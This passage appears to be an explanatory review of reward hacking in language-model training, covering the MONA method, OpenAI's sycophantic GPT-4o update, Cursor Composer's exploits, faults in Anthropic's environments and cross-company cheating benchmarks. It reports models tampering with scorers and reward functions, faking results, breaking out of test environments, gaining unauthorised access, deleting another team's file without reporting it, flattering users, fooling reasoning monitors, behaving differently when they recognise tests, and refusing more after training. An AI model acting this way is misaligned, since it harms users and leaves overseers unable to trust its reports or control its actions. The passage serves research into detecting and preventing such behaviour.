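Some hacks take several steps, of which each looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reason to learn them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, an action gets credit only for its own reward:

r = immediate reward + approval

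The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. A judge rewards the tests for being correct but doesn't check whether they are thorough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the program then earns 0.4 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the test-writing step is credited with 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the judge's 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests trivial.

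The results matched this reasoning across ten runs of each method. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. In a second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions based on the summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training produced summaries whose tone conveyed nationality. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without that information. In the third experiment, set in a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With a long enough planning horizon, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but the MONA agent didn't.

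MONA is a form of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based shaping, it is designed to change which policy is best. How well it works depends on the overseer. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from the value function of a well-behaved policy and added noise. When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to solve the task, but at some horizon it could still solve it without hacking.

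The approval must not depend on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval, the agent again learned to convey nationality. This requirement rules out many of the process rewards described earlier. For example, Choudhury's step scores come from the average outcome after each action, so they would reward the steps that set up a successful hack.

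MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The method also lowers performance when the best strategy is one the overseer wouldn't have approved, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think it's better to look for hacks directly. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so the performance loss for an agent that works for a hundred turns is unknown.

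### Rewarding good behaviour directly

If a bad habit learned in one area can spread to others, a good one might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote scenarios involving 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas that included health, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these scenarios and compared the result with a model trained for the same amount on ordinary data alone.

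The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. A version trained only on health scenarios improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of these, which used coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, the model's score for not hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

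The reward mattered more than the scenarios. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

The drawback was that the model refused more often. The share of requests it refused at least in part rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats and from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations. These extra refusals don't explain the gains, because the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models answered. Its scores in science, mathematics and programming did not fall.

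The training may also protect a model against later harm. After further training on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. The protection may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

A reward-seeking model could show many of the same improvements. The training rewards honest and careful answers, and a model that learned that graders like such answers would also give them on evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested the model on 16 evaluations built from real user conversations, which reduces a related worry that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. It improved on 14 of them, by a smaller average of 3.6 points. Researchers could measure the model's grader gap before and after the training to find out whether it had become more honest or better at pleasing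 graders.

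## Observations of released models and real training runs

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the mix of rewards used to train GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

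OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more reward, and training favours it, once w exceeds one third.

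The new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore had much the same weakness as the new reward, since a model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI began the release on 24 April. It changed the model's standing instructions three days later and started restoring the old version the day after that. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

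This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The company did not report a comparison run that changed only the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Cursor had already trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept.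 *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor uses live data because it can simulate a computer very realistically but not a user. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no sample sizes or error ranges. These measures also seem close to the signals Composer trains on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

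Composer learned to exploit its rewards in at least two ways. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. As a hypothetical example, if success earns +1 and failure −1, an ordinary attempt at a task with a 20 per cent chance of success averages −0.6, while a broken call incurs no penalty. Training can't directly reinforce discarded examples, but it presumably made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls took up a growing share. Cursor fixed the problem by counting examples with broken calls as negative.

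The other exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

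Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking a bigger risk, because every stage from data collection to the reward formula may contain a fault to exploit. They also think hacking is harder to get away with, because real users complain when the agent doesn't do the work. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then raising it makes the model better by definition. But it is unclear whether the reward does capture what users want. Users will notice an agent that stops editing, but Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour, and a flaw in the code may not show until much later. Users can also like a flawed model, which is why the GPT-4o update passed its A/B test.

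### Faults in a developer's training environments

Anthropic has described similar problems in training that didn't depend on live users. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

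By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated those only once they were fixed. The figure is a share of environments, not attempts, so it doesn't measure how often a model cheated. It may also be too low, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

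In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Anthropic then tested whether rewarded cheating could produce similar behaviour. It trained a model on 80 of its real environments that either a model had hacked in an earlier training run or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

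This result supports the link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour that some of the earlier experiments found, and it comes from a large model and real training environments. But every environment in the training set was hackable. A normal run would contain a far smaller share of hackable environments, and the experiment doesn't show what effect a small share has.

Anthropic suspected that such faults had contributed to incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no single root cause for this bias. The bias didn't increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding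 it. The role of faulty rewards therefore remains a hypothesis.

In the same assessment, Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance. One practical difficulty is the backlog of unchecked environments. Another is that a monitor can accept false claims from the model it is watching. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

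Earlier results on such monitors had been encouraging. METR (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor almost always detected this. That monitor only had to identify what the model was doing, while Anthropic's also had to judge whether the model's reasons were sound.

### How often released models cheat

Developers report on their own models and choose what to publish. The most current source for comparisons across companies is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios, keep them private so that they don't end up in training data, and run the models on them.

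Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of program files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

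| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

No training takes place in these runs, so "reward hacking" means cheating of a kind that earlier training may have rewarded. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model scores 4 per cent if it cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheats 4 per cent of the time in all of them. In the first case the model has a specific fault that a developer could look for, while in the second it might cheat occasionally on almost anything.

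With so few scenarios, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models could easily change. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The UK AI Security Institute found a narrower range of cheating rates among somewhat older models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models may cheat at the same rate.

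These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's. The institute tested only cybersecurity tasks, in which a model searches for a hidden piece of text, and counted any shortcut that the rules banned or that fell outside the task's scope. These shortcuts could include searching the web for the answer or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, where there may be less reason to probe the surroundings.

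NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts from 40 tasks in Cybench, another security benchmark, for agents that had solved a task by finding its solution online. It identified three instances for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for several other models, including Claude Opus 4. This count covers only one kind of cheating, and only successful cases. Because the results depend so much on the definition used, the three sets of figures can't be read as a trend.

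Any such count also depends on someone recognising the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at this. Efroni builds known loopholes into a benchmark of command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The program can still miss cheating that doesn't use the planted loopholes.

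### What users report

Benchmarks can't show what happens in everyday work. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and the published set includes only those it labelled with at least 90 per cent confidence. The project describes them as reports, not verified events.

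Only 217 of the reports, or 6 per cent, are labelled "reward hacking", despite the project's name. Faked metrics account for 87 reports and tampering with tests for 45, though a report can have several labels. The largest category, with 1,566 reports, is overeagerness, which may or may not be related to rewards. About 41 per cent of all reports involved no real damage, and 3.4 per cent involved severe or irreversible harm.

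The collection can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Its sources over-represent programmers, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly dishonest summary. Most importantly for reward hacking, users can only report problems they notice. Convincingly faked results go unreported, so the 6 per cent could be far below the true share. The reports are more useful as a list of failures that a benchmark should cover.

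### Why a low rate does not reveal its cause

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests someone built. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. At least three changes could produce a drop like this.

The rewards may have improved. If a developer finds and repairs hackable environments, as Anthropic tried to do during its freeze, training reinforces less cheating. Or the developer may have left some faulty rewards in place and added training that counteracts their effects. Anthropic found evidence that environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking. A model trained this way might still have learned some cheating, which further training could bring out again.

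The model may also have become better at recognising tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of test runs and never cheats in those, but cheats in 16 per cent of the others. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 per cent, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but its rate in real work that it doesn't mistake for a test would be 16 per cent. Nothing suggests that this invented case describes GPT-6.2 Astra, but the benchmark score alone couldn't rule it out. Keeping the test items private stops a model from memorising them, but it may still recognise the style of a test.

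Models' recognition that an environment is simulated can also raise the measured rate of harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better if they believed the systems were real, but this is not much reassurance, because the model in the original incident kept calling real systems a simulation.

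A low cheating rate may also hold only in the setting where it was measured, and a benchmark that runs each agent alone would miss cheating that agents copy from teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did when the cheat was labelled "accepted". Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no teammates' work on display, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.

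Researchers can't separate the possible causes from the finished model alone. They would need checkpoints from before and after each change to the rewards or the training, and would have to test each checkpoint with and without signs that the task is a test. They could also measure the grader gap at each checkpoint. Developers have these checkpoints, but an outside tester such as Gray Swan usually sees only the released version.
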